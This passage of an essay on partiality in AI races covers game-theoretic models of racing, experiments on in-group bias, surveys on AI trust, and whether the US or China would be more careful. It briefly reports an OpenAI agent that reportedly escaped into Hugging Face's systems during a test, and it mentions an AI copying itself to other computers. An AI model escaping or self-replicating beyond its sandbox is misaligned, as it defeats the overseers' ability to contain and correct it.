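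Parfit thinks governments can leave their citizens worse off when each gives priority to its own. The problem "comes from the giving of priority", so it arises even though each government is favouring other people rather than itself. Two lawyers who each do their best for their own client can likewise leave both clients worse off.

Aims about one's own conduct can fail in the same way. *Agent-Relative Consequentialism and Collective Self-Defeat* (Hammerton, 2020) discusses a case in which Charlie and Debbie will each kill three children unless treated. Each has a drug that would prevent one of their own killings if they took it, or two of the other's if they gave it away. If both take their own drug, each kills two children, but if they swap, each kills only one. Even a lab that cared only about not causing a catastrophe itself might therefore do better by exchanging safety research with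 a competitor than by withholding it.

An AI race can have this structure too. Suppose two governments each have an even chance of finishing first, and each project carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. Either government could skip some tests, raising its project's risk to 13% and its chance of winning to 70% if the other stays careful. If both skip tests, their chances are even again. On the scale used earlier, where a safe rival victory scores 1 − *g*, each government's expected score is:

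| Value gap (*g*) | Both careful | Only it skips tests | Only the rival skips tests | Both skip tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.879 | 0.879 | 0.870 |
| 0.1 | 0.855 | 0.852 | 0.818 | 0.827 |
| 0.2 | 0.810 | 0.825 | 0.757 | 0.783 |

With a gap of 0.2, each government does better by skipping tests whatever the other does. But when both skip them, each scores 0.783 instead of 0.810, because everyone's risk of extinction rises from 10% to 13% and neither government is more likely to win. An American or Chinese official could regret this without caring at all about the other country's aims.

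With no gap, each government does best by being careful, whatever the other does. With a gap of 0.1, each does best by doing what it expects the other to do, whether that is being careful or skipping tests. So the amount of partiality determines whether the governments need only trust each other or also need a way to prevent cheating.

### Whether this refutes partiality

A defender of partiality could say the two parents acted rightly and were unlucky to face such a choice. Parfit replies that morality is not "a set of pointless rules, intended merely to test our obedience". Anyone who thinks parents should protect their children must care whether the children end up protected. If everyone successfully follows a moral theory and each person achieves their own moral aims less well as a result, that counts against the theory.

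Parfit proposes revising the theory only where it fails in this way. In those cases, everyone should ideally do whatever best achieves the aims of each. Since some people won't, Parfit adds that each person should cooperate if they believe enough others will. For example, poor fishermen who are overfishing should limit their catches if enough of them do so that the children of those who hold back are better fed than if nobody had.

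Even then, each fisherman could feed his own children slightly better by cheating. His love for them therefore gives him no reason to keep to the limit, and Parfit thinks he needs a duty to do so. A government that had signed a treaty to slow AI development would be in a similar position. It might serve its citizens better by secretly breaking the treaty while its rival kept to it. On Parfit's view it should still comply, because both peoples are better off if both governments do.

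Parfit sees one difference between parents and governments. A parent who was able to let their own child die to save three others might not love the child enough, so it may be better on the whole for parents to lack that ability. This reason does not apply to governments, and Parfit thinks they should be able to stop putting their citizens first when this would be better for all their citizens.

Hammerton considers the objection that these revisions are introduced only to rescue the theory. One reply is that people often judge acts one at a time and overlook their combined effects, and the revisions correct that mistake. Hammerton also cites several philosophers who think ordinary morality already contains rules that prevent self-defeat, and notes that Parfit made a significant concession to them in 1986. If those philosophers are right, ordinary morality needs no revision.

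The argument for cooperation doesn't seem to undermine partial preferences. It even relies on them, since each side cooperates to better serve its own aims. An American can still hope that America wins, provided this hope doesn't stop her government from joining an agreement that would serve both countries' aims.

But the argument doesn't require a government to hold back alone. With only two rivals, "enough others" means the other one. The argument also applies only if racing leaves both sides worse off, and a clear leader may not be worse off. Suppose the American project would have a 90% chance of winning if both sides skipped tests. With a gap of 0.2, the United States would score about 0.853. It would score only 0.810 under a treaty that made both sides careful but also evened their chances, so partiality would give it a reason to refuse.

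A treaty that left the American chance of winning at 90% would raise the American score to 0.882. China's score would also rise, from 0.713 to 0.738, although China would still probably lose. More generally, reducing both projects' risks equally without changing either side's chance of winning benefits both sides at any gap below 1. It is therefore important for a treaty to separate how dangerous the race is from who is likely to win it.

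### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how rivalry reduces safety, which later research on AI races often cites. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Its speed is its capability minus its safety, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

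A team scores 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity". It is the same quantity as the value gap *g*. For example, in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as disaster.

Suppose both teams know that the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by reducing its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It would then score about *s* − *d*, since that is its chance of avoiding disaster. If it stays back, it scores (1 − *g*)*s*. The follower therefore stays back only if

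*s* − *d* ≤ (1 − *g*)*s*

which simplifies to *s* ≤ *d*/*g*. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety at *d*/*g*, or at 1 if its lead is at least as large as the gap. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and a gap of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5, so there is a 50% risk of disaster. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower could overtake it and score almost 0.4, compared with the 0.36 it would score by staying behind. With a gap of 0.2, the same leader can be completely safe.

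Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but their derivation uses only the trailing team's. If the United States is ahead, China's aversion to an American victory forces it to cut corners, rather than its own aversion to a Chinese one. An American government that wanted more time for safety could therefore gain some by making an American victory less threatening to China, whereas talk of dominating the world would have the opposite effect.

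Risk also depends on the number of teams and what they know. Suppose capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and enmity is 0.5. Two teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, face a 50% risk of disaster, and five such teams face an 80% risk. If two teams know both capabilities, the average risk is 67%, because a team that can see a close competitor behind it has to cut safety to stay ahead. Halving enmity to 0.25 lowers the risk for two teams to zero if they know neither capability and to 42% if they know both.

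The model leaves out negotiation, monitoring and changes of mind, since each team chooses its level of safety once. In the unpublished paper *AI races*, Ord argues that companies are unlikely to end up with very low levels of safety because every party would prefer some other arrangement, such as drawing lots to decide who drops out. In the earlier example with a gap of 0.2, two governments that both expect to skip tests would each score 0.810 instead of 0.783 if they tossed a coin and let the winner proceed carefully, but it would be difficult to get the loser to stop.

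### Sharing the prize

Bova and colleagues use the race model to study a different arrangement, a windfall clause, in which companies promise to give away much of any enormous profit they make from AI. Those who lose the race are then less badly off, which lowers the effective value gap.

If each company in the race with a lead of 0.2 and a gap of 0.4 pledges half the prize to causes that both sides value at 0.8, on a scale where disaster is 0 and their own victory is 1, then under Bova and colleagues' formula the effective gap falls to about 0.22, the leader's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 10%. The leader's expected score rises from 0.5 to 0.81, even though it gives away half its winnings, and the follower's rises from 0.3 to 0.63.

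Bova and colleagues find that companies benefit in a wide range of cases from joining an agreement to share the winner's windfall, and more often when the competition is more dangerous. This suggests that parties that care only about their own side could agree to share, but someone would have to make the winner pay. Bova and colleagues note that a company with a large enough windfall might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The problem would be worse between states, since no court could make a country with an overwhelming military advantage share its power.

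### Stopping when rivals can see each other

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He said he thought so. Anthropic's Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin with this exchange and ask what makes such coordination hard.

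In one model, two companies keep improving their technology until they choose to stop for good. A company's profit rises as its own technology advances and falls as its rival's does. The most advanced technology also creates a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits, but the risk disappears once both have stopped. At some point, a company would gain too little from another step to justify the danger, even if its rival stood still.

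If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond this point, because a company that stops there knows its rival will notice and then prefer to stop too. Competition still makes them continue longer than a company without a serious rival would. With one set of values that Fudenberg and Koh plot, such a company would stop after about 1.9 units of time, while two evenly matched companies could continue until about 3.5, when the risk per unit of time is nearly twice as high.

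Now suppose that each company learns of the other's stop only after a delay. During the delay, the company that has stopped falls behind and its rival keeps adding to the danger. If the delay is long enough, it can be rational for both companies never to stop, and disaster then becomes certain.

Distrust can have the same effect. Fudenberg and Koh also consider companies that think their rival might be a fanatic who will never stop. If they trust each other too little, they always race until disaster, even if both are rational. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race until disaster. Faster detection doesn't always help, because it can tempt each company to wait to see the other stop first.

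In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), companies can slow down, pause and resume. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible only while the leading company is ahead of it. Companies can race at full speed or pace themselves. A leader that paces itself stops at a chosen distance ahead of safety research and waits for either the research or its rival to catch up.

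When companies respond to their current positions rather than to past conduct, racing is the only stable outcome if the danger is low. If the danger is moderate, both racing and pacing are stable, and if it is high, only pacing is. Suppose both companies' profits would grow by 20% a year if both developed at full speed, safety research advances half as fast as development can, and both companies start level with safety research. Both would then earn more by pacing than by racing if the danger from racing was equivalent to at least a 10% chance of disaster each year.

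Pacing is also easier when companies are more patient and safety research is faster, but even very fast safety research doesn't rule out a race. Secret progress makes pacing harder. A company that can hide its best models for a while can build a larger lead before its rival can respond, so it has more reason to break the shared pace.

This is compatible with the 2013 finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, because the teams in that earlier model choose only once and can use the knowledge only to cut their safety to match a close rival. In the 2026 models, a company that slows down can expect its rival to see this and slow down too. Inspections that showed only who was ahead might therefore do harm, whereas inspections that quickly showed whether a rival had stopped would be much more useful.

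The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh say that companies concerned about society's losses would find pacing easier. Their results are mildly encouraging about partiality, since even completely selfish parties may restrain themselves if they think the danger is great enough. Real parties might not, because President Trump has dismissed the danger, and a company that did so in the model would race.

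### How people behave in a small race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to run a company competing for technological supremacy. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of ending the game. Whoever had taken more steps won 100 units of play money, worth £2.

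A winner who had always chosen Unsafe then faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything they had earned in the race, depending on their group. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk, and the loser faced no risk.

The main analysis covers 338 people and starts from the second round:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% |
| 60% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 56.4% |

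Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. They had also expected people's general willingness to gamble to predict how often they chose Unsafe, but it didn't.

These choices greatly reduced the players' earnings. Two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each on average. Two who always chose Unsafe would earn about 61 each with a maximum risk of 10%, 27 with a maximum of 60%, and 7 with a maximum of 90%. Unsafe was understandably tempting, though, because in a nine-round game against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice would win the prize, with only a 10% chance of losing it even in the most dangerous group.

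The opponent's previous choice did seem to matter. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their original predictions had failed. In an analysis that allowed for some pairs being more reckless than others, the association was less than half as strong as in a comparable version of the main one and narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is also uncertain. It appears mainly when both players have just chosen Safe, and it is significant in only some versions of the analysis.

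The experiment is therefore modest evidence that people match a rival's recklessness. It is weaker evidence about how they would act when risking a catastrophe, because the players risked only their own money and losing the race protected them from the danger. If an AI kills everyone, the loser dies too, which should make people more reluctant to provoke a rival.

### If the rival will race anyway

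*Against racing to AGI* contains a more general case for restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first describe the race as its supporters see it, then change the payoffs as they argue against each assumption. They intend only the order of the numbers to matter:

| What happens | Supporters' view | After the objections |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side races | 3 | 5 |
| Only one's own side races | 4 | 3 |
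| Both sides race | 2 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

The supporters think each side should race whatever the other does. If both race, the payoff falls from 2 to 1 because haste makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely. For example, dangerous-capability tests are of little use to a developer that would fall too far behind if it stopped when its system failed them. Legislatures and voters also need time to respond, however quickly AI improves. The payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 3 because even the first to finish might not gain a decisive advantage. If neither side races, cooperation raises the payoff from 3 to 5.

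With the revised payoffs, each side should hold back if the other does, but race if the other races. If the numbers were exact, a government would do better by holding back as long as it saw more than a one-in-three chance that its rival would too. The race with a gap of 0.1 has the same structure, but there a government would do better by running all its tests only if it saw more than about a 74% chance that its rival would do the same.

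A supporter of racing can reply that the rival will race anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a government should do if it is certain of this, but they think that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to do so. They also argued in 2025 that there wasn't yet a race. Governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and many leading models were open-weight. This may be less true now that American officials talk much more about beating China, though Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also feared that such talk could start a race.

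Testing is the safer response even when a rival is certain to race. In the example with even chances, the overall risk of extinction is 13% if both governments skip tests. If only the rival does, the risk is about 12.1%, because the careful project still wins 30% of the time. A government that skips tests in response therefore has to justify its choice by the value gap rather than by safety.

A government could also respond to a racing rival by threatening sabotage or cyberattacks against any project that goes too far, an approach known as mutually assured AI malfunction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time but doubt it could last, since better algorithms would eventually let developers do without huge, vulnerable data centres. Such threats could also lead to war, especially if projects became so well protected that only missiles could stop them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum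 are more confident about agreements with inspections and severe economic penalties for cheating. Penalties matter because a government with a large value gap might cheat even if it trusted its rival completely.

### Why preferring one risk does not justify taking it

A government that prefers a 10% risk from its own project to a 10% risk from its rival's hasn't shown that it may take either risk. Similarly, a doctor might choose one dangerous operation over another if those were the only options, but that preference wouldn't justify operating on a patient who would recover with rest.

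A joint slowdown that cut both projects' risks to 4% and left their chances of winning even would be better for both governments than racing at a 10% risk, whatever the value gap *g*. A sufficiently partial government might still prefer a certain victory, though nobody can offer it one in a real race. A certain victory with a 10% risk of catastrophe scores 0.9, while the joint slowdown scores 0.96(1 − *g*/2), which is lower if *g* is above 0.125.

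Unlike the doctor, who can simply prescribe rest, a government can't bring about a slowdown alone, because both sides have to take part. But it can propose one, offer inspections and find out whether the rival accepts. If it refuses to try because it would rather win, it can't excuse the risk by saying it had no alternative. If it makes a serious offer and the rival refuses, it has a much better excuse, but it would still have to explain why it should build a dangerous system rather than try again or press the rival to stop.

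Companies are in a similar position. A lab can't bind its competitors, but it can say publicly what limits it would accept if they did too, and ask governments to enforce those limits. Hassabis's and Amodei's answers at Davos were a start. The answers didn't commit either company to anything, but they make it harder for either to argue later that nobody wanted to slow down.

### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

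Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026. Fudenberg and Koh report that Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk supported the idea. They also mention an open letter in which over 1,300 computer scientists urged the US government to back international work on the tools needed for a slowdown. China's commerce ministry dismissed Amodei's essay, and Trump ruled out combining efforts because the United States was "leading by a lot". The two governments still agreed to hold their "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November.

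The agreement shows that two governments which both want to win can agree to talk. It is weak evidence that they could agree to slow down, because even a government that meant to break every promise might attend talks. A harder test would be whether either accepts a limit that it could gain from secretly breaking. Inspectors would have to detect violations quickly, which is easier while the most advanced systems need enormous data centres. Talks could still do some good before such a limit is accepted if they persuaded each side that the other wasn't so fanatical that it would never stop.

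Trump's reason for refusing makes some sense for a country that is ahead and favours itself, since it could lose from a treaty that evened the odds, but it doesn't justify refusing a treaty that lowered the risk and preserved the American lead. Beijing would find that treaty harder to accept, especially since American restrictions already keep the best chips out of China. China might gain from it and still hold out for better terms. Washington could offer access to chips or a share of the benefits in return for inspections. Either offer would give up some of the American advantage, but if *Racing to the Precipice* is right about the side that is behind, making defeat less frightening for China would also give the United States more time to be careful.

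## Whether a state or company can judge its own risk fairly

In the examples so far, each party has known how dangerous both projects are. A real government or company has to estimate the risks, and it has a motive to conclude that its own project is safer, because that conclusion would give it an impartial reason to build what it already wanted to build.

### Two estimates that mirror each other

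Suppose American officials put the risk of catastrophe from the American project at 5% and from the Chinese project at 20%, while Chinese officials believe the reverse. A Peruvian with no reason to trust either government more than the other could average their estimates:

| | American project | Chinese project |
|---|---|---|
| American estimate | 5% | 20% |
| Chinese estimate | 20% | 5% |
| Average | 12.5% | 12.5% |

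Averaging removes the advantage of 15 percentage points that each side claims, as does any other rule that treats the two governments alike. Both risks would be 5% if she believed each government only about its own project, which it knows best, and 20% if she believed each only about its rival's, which it has no motive to flatter. To rank one project as riskier, she would need a reason to trust one government more. If she gave the American estimates twice as much weight as the Chinese ones, she would put the American risk at 10% and the Chinese risk at 15%. That difference of 5 percentage points is a third of what Washington claims.

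On a scale where a safe American victory scores 1 and catastrophe scores 0, with a value gap of 0.05, the American officials' own estimates make an American victory better by 0.19. If they accepted the averages, the advantage would be only about 0.04, all of it due to the value gap. They would also have to accept that their project was two and a half times as dangerous as they had thought, which matters more if they are deciding whether to build it at all.

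The officials might object that they have seen test results the Peruvian hasn't, and nobody has to give up good evidence because somebody else disagrees. But the Chinese officials have also seen results from their own labs, and may feel equally sure. If an American official can offer only her confidence, outsiders have no more reason to believe her than her Chinese counterpart. Courts don't let a judge hear a case against a company whose shares she owns, because even if she decided it fairly, nobody else could be confident that she had.

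### Experiments on favouring one's own group

The dot-estimating experiments that McMahan cites are known as minimal-group studies. FORRT's *Minimal Group Effect* describes others in which experimenters grouped people by which of two painters they preferred. People favoured their own group even though everyone was anonymous and they gained nothing by it. FORRT also cites Pechar and Kranton's 2017 review of four decades of such studies, which found that the strength of the bias depended on the circumstances.

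These experiments may exaggerate how biased people normally are. *Manufacturing Pessimism* points out that the experimenters withhold the information people usually rely on to divide things fairly, such as who needs or deserves more, and that participants generally realise they are in an experiment. Deliberation may reduce the bias. Maeda and Hashimoto (2020), in *Time Pressure and In-group Favoritism in a Minimal Group Paradigm*, found clear favouritism among people who decided intuitively, but none among those made to deliberate. A government that spends months on a risk assessment might benefit in the same way, though its officials would deliberate mostly with one another.

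People care more about nationality than about a taste in painting. *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment from December 2018 in which 18,411 people each made 12 decisions about sharing with a partner. In each decision, people started with 10 units of money and chose how many to give to the partner, who received double that amount and could give to them on the same terms. Each unit was worth two and a half minutes' average pay in the person's country. The partner changed every time and could be a compatriot, a foreigner or someone of unknown nationality.

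People gave more to compatriots in all 42 countries, and the difference was statistically significant in 39. Overall, the difference was small, at 0.22 standard deviations. If the gifts were normally distributed, a random gift to a compatriot would be larger than one to someone else about 56% of the time. The effect was 0.23 in the United States and 0.38 in China, but only 0.05 in Peru. Romano and colleagues found far more variation among people within countries than between countries, and the rule of law and the quality of government made no significant difference.

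Most of the decisions involved imaginary money, but the researchers paid some participants in Brazil, India and Poland according to their choices, and those participants favoured compatriots no less. People favoured compatriots just as much when they knew their choices would stay private, so concern for their reputations was probably not the reason.

Later studies broadly support these findings, but their results differ on how much countries vary. *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries* found favouritism in every country it covered, though the amount varied substantially. Overall, the odds of a generous choice were 4.57 times as high when the other person belonged to the participant's own group. Participants who were more generous in general discriminated more. *Identity and Institutions as Foundations of Ingroup Favoritism* (2024) found that people in 17 countries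 showed more favouritism if they considered their national institutions trustworthy and benevolent. Kindness and public spirit therefore don't seem to protect people from this bias, which should concern lab staff who pride themselves on both.

These studies examine how people treat one another, not how they estimate danger. *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* adds that most of the evidence on favouritism concerns cooperation, and that failing to cooperate with outsiders is not the same as competing against them. Participants in Romano and colleagues' experiment also expected compatriots to give more, which is the result most relevant to an AI race. They had some reason to expect this, since people did give more to compatriots. But people all over the world expected it of their own nation, so the expectation is little evidence of which nation is the most trustworthy in general. A government's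 belief that its own engineers are more careful could have a similar origin.

### Whom people trust with AI

In surveys about AI, people also favor their own country. *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 55% of adults across 25 countries trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025), which covers the same countries, the medians were 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

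Among Americans, 44% trusted the United States and 13% trusted China, a gap of 31 percentage points, compared with only 10 points between the two medians. This suggests that Americans' nationality explains much of their preference, but not all of it, since foreigners also tended to trust the United States more. Trust in China varied widely by country. Only 7% of Japanese adults trusted it, while more Kenyans, Nigerians and South Africans trusted it than distrusted it. People with a favourable view of either power also trusted it more on AI, so their answers may reflect its general reputation more than any knowledge of its safety work.

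### Surveys on racing and slowing down

Many Americans want their country to lead in AI when a survey question mentions no drawback. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) asked 2,000 people how important American leadership was, on a scale from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). 37% chose 10, and 72% chose 6 or higher. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 43% of adults called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, while 22% called it not too important or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% versus 34%).

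RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China led, and 38% chose 10. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND infers that the worry comes from people's view of China rather than of AI. If so, the worry is poor evidence that Chinese AI would be more dangerous.

In two polls, most people preferred careful AI development to fast development. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten registered voters preferred careful development to manage potential risks to the United States, while two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a poll with a similar question that didn't mention China. In it, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time,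 even if this delayed breakthroughs, and 23% wanted them to move fast even if they made mistakes. The results are close, so mentioning China may have made little difference, but the questions also differed in other ways.

Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about the trade-off more directly in April 2026. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety* reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the lead might pass to China. A year earlier, a majority in another of the firm's surveys had supported keeping the American lead and slowing China's progress. These answers are compatible, because people can want to keep the lead and still accept some risk of losing it in exchange for stricter rules.

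Arguments about the rivalry can also change people's answers. The conservative polling organisation America's New Majority Project asked the same question before and after people considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%. In an earlier experiment described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, most messages about an arms race barely changed preferences, but one reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found support for federal oversight ranging from 59% to 78%, depending on the question.

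Many Americans also seem unwilling to let companies judge their own risks. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% of likely voters preferred required government reviews of the most capable models to voluntary ones, and 62% preferred government-led safety standards, compared with 24% who preferred company-led ones. In the Fox poll, a combined 61% chose Congress, the states or the president to oversee AI, although the technology industry was the most popular single choice, at 28%.

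Evidence from China is thinner. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey in which more than 14,000 people in seven countries compared pairs of imaginary regulations and chose the one they preferred. Each regulation promoted either innovation or safety, gave authority to either governments or companies, and was either national or international. Overall, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation if it promoted safety rather than innovation. Americans clearly preferred safety, and Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but the Chinese result was not statistically significant. Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation, while Americans had no clear preference.

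The Jamestown Foundation published an older survey of students at elite Chinese universities, in which 35% supported a pause on large AI systems and 43% opposed one. The survey report compares this with a 2023 American poll in which 58% to 61% supported a pause. The two surveys are weak evidence that Chinese people in general are less cautious than Americans, because the Chinese survey covered only elite students, and Lundgren and Tallberg found that elites across their seven countries favoured safety less strongly than other people did.

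Respondents in these surveys did not have to choose between equal risks from their own country and a rival, so the surveys don't measure partiality in the test case. They do suggest that an American government would struggle to claim that its citizens had approved a dangerous race.

### Which side would be more careful

Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, gives a reason to expect caution from China. In Patel's podcast interview *Xi Jinping’s paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*, he says the Communist Party is afraid that someone, perhaps even inside the Party, will use AI to take its power. He cites a Davos speech by Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier he considers responsible for AI, who said that China couldn't go all out on the technology without knowing what the brakes were. Shih expects the Party to place people in agencies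 and companies who can stop a system. He is "all but certain" that somebody at DeepSeek can already do this, because every major Chinese internet company has a team that can.

On this account, the Party has reason to be careful even if it doesn't care about humanity, because an AI that escaped human control would end the Party's rule too. An American who thinks Chinese leaders care only about power therefore has some reason to expect them to guard against losing control of AI, even if the same motive would make life worse if China won and kept its AI under control.

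The interview also contains reasons for doubt. When Patel asks what would make officials shut down an AI, Shih gives the example of one that spreads material about Falun Gong, a banned spiritual movement, faster than the censors can remove it. Officials looking for forbidden content might miss an AI that copies itself to other computers but produces nothing subversive. Shih also thinks that the Party repeatedly makes bad policy because it will accept slower growth and even deaths to keep its power. According to Shih, Xi Jinping cares a great deal about beating the United States in technology, and Xi's colleagues no longer dare to disagree with him. If Xi decided that winning was urgent, they might hesitate to tell him that the leading Chinese system was dangerous.

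An American engineer can take a warning to the press or Congress, as Coxon took his to reporters, while a Chinese engineer would probably have to report the problem privately and hope a superior listened. This is an American advantage, but a public warning makes AI safer only if someone acts on it, and President Trump has likened such fears to hoaxes.

Each side can also point to failures by the other. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, mentions an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped into the company Hugging Face's systems during a test. An open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain it. The incident counts against OpenAI's precautions, but a developer that never ran such tests would have no incidents to report. American officials can cite tests in which DeepSeek's safeguards failed far more often than those of American models. The US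 government, which is hardly neutral, did that research, but DeepSeek releases its models openly, so researchers in any country can repeat the tests. Outsiders can't examine closed American models as freely.

China may also be racing less hard than many Americans assume. Transformer reports that the country's main AI strategy never mentions human-level AI or superintelligence and concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The latest five-year plan says only that China will explore paths towards general AI. The government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a large state project would need. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) contrasts the American story of a desperate race with the very different account Kulacki heard from an expert at a leading Chinese university.

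A country that isn't in a hurry has less reason to neglect safety, but it isn't necessarily being careful. China's lack of hurry may be partly due to a shortage of chips. If it obtained the chips or came to believe that the United States was about to win, it might speed up without having developed the safety methods it would then need.

American developers publish more about safety and their critics can speak more freely, while the Chinese government probably has more power to stop a project and may have less desire to race. None of this evidence seems strong enough to support a difference as large as 5% versus 20% in either direction.

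### How companies sold the race

American beliefs about China's intentions come partly from companies that profit from them. According to Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started a Manhattan Project for human-level AI, and argued that OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that a California bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI".

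Companies have used the argument that America must win the AI race to support different policies. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on President Trump's AI plan, including to support looser copyright restrictions on training data. Nvidia says America wins by selling its chips to the world, while Anthropic wants tighter controls on them. Xiao (2026) writes in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that the language of winning the race now dominates many policy discussions in the United States.

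A biased source can still be right. Readers should give less weight to the source's word, but not to evidence that anyone can check. Altman's claim about a Manhattan Project depended on his word, for example, while the evidence of AI surveillance in Xinjiang does not depend on Anthropic's. Transformer accepts that some people who warn about China are sincere and have legitimate concerns.

Transformer discloses that it also has a connection to the dispute. Its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded RAND and another research organisation that Transformer says helped to shape the Biden administration's views on China. Dismissing every claim from an interested party would therefore mean dismissing some of the evidence about lobbying.

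Exaggerated claims about a race can also become self-fulfilling. The opening line of the Trump administration's AI plan says that the United States is in a race for global dominance. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that this line made life very difficult for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. If such people lose influence, the Chinese project may become more dangerous, and the Americans who exaggerated the danger will seem to have been right.

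### Evidence that could restore a claimed advantage

Suppose each project is equally likely to be a careful one with a 5% risk or a careless one with a 20% risk. An outsider would put the risk from each at 12.5%, as the Peruvian did. Any government can claim its project is careful, so the claim doesn't change her estimate. But suppose an inspector passes 80% of careful projects and 20% of careless ones. If the American project passes, she should think it 80% likely to be careful and put its risk at 8%. If it fails, she should put its risk at 17%.

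A pass is weaker evidence when the inspector depends on the developers for money. If such an inspector passed 90% of careful projects and 70% of careless ones, a pass would lower her estimate only from 12.5% to about 11.6%. Inspectors should also examine both projects with the same tests and publish failures as well as passes. Otherwise, each government could advertise only the results that suited it.

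A record of stopping can also be good evidence that a developer is careful, if careless developers would be unlikely to do the same. Delaying a launch shows much more care when a rival is overtaking the company than when the company is far ahead and gives up little by waiting. Anthropic's six-week training delay falls somewhere between these two cases. A government could build a similar record by stopping one of its own developers after a failed test, even if the country lost its lead as a result.

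Agreeing on standards before seeing the results could make it harder for both sides to excuse their own projects. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests surveying AI experts in the United States and China about the main risks and the best ways to address them. According to the paper, many of the answers would probably contradict each other, but there could be unexpected agreement between experts in the two countries. The paper also urges companies to work out what safety conditions would be enough for development to continue under an international agreement. A company that had published such conditions in advance would find it harder to lower them quietly when its model fell short.

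The inspectors need not come from either country. In Pew's 2025 survey, a median of 53% of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, well above the share who trusted the United States or China. Among Americans, 43% trusted the EU, almost as many as trusted their own country. The survey didn't include China. Beijing might object that many European countries are American allies, so it would probably want inspectors from other countries as well.
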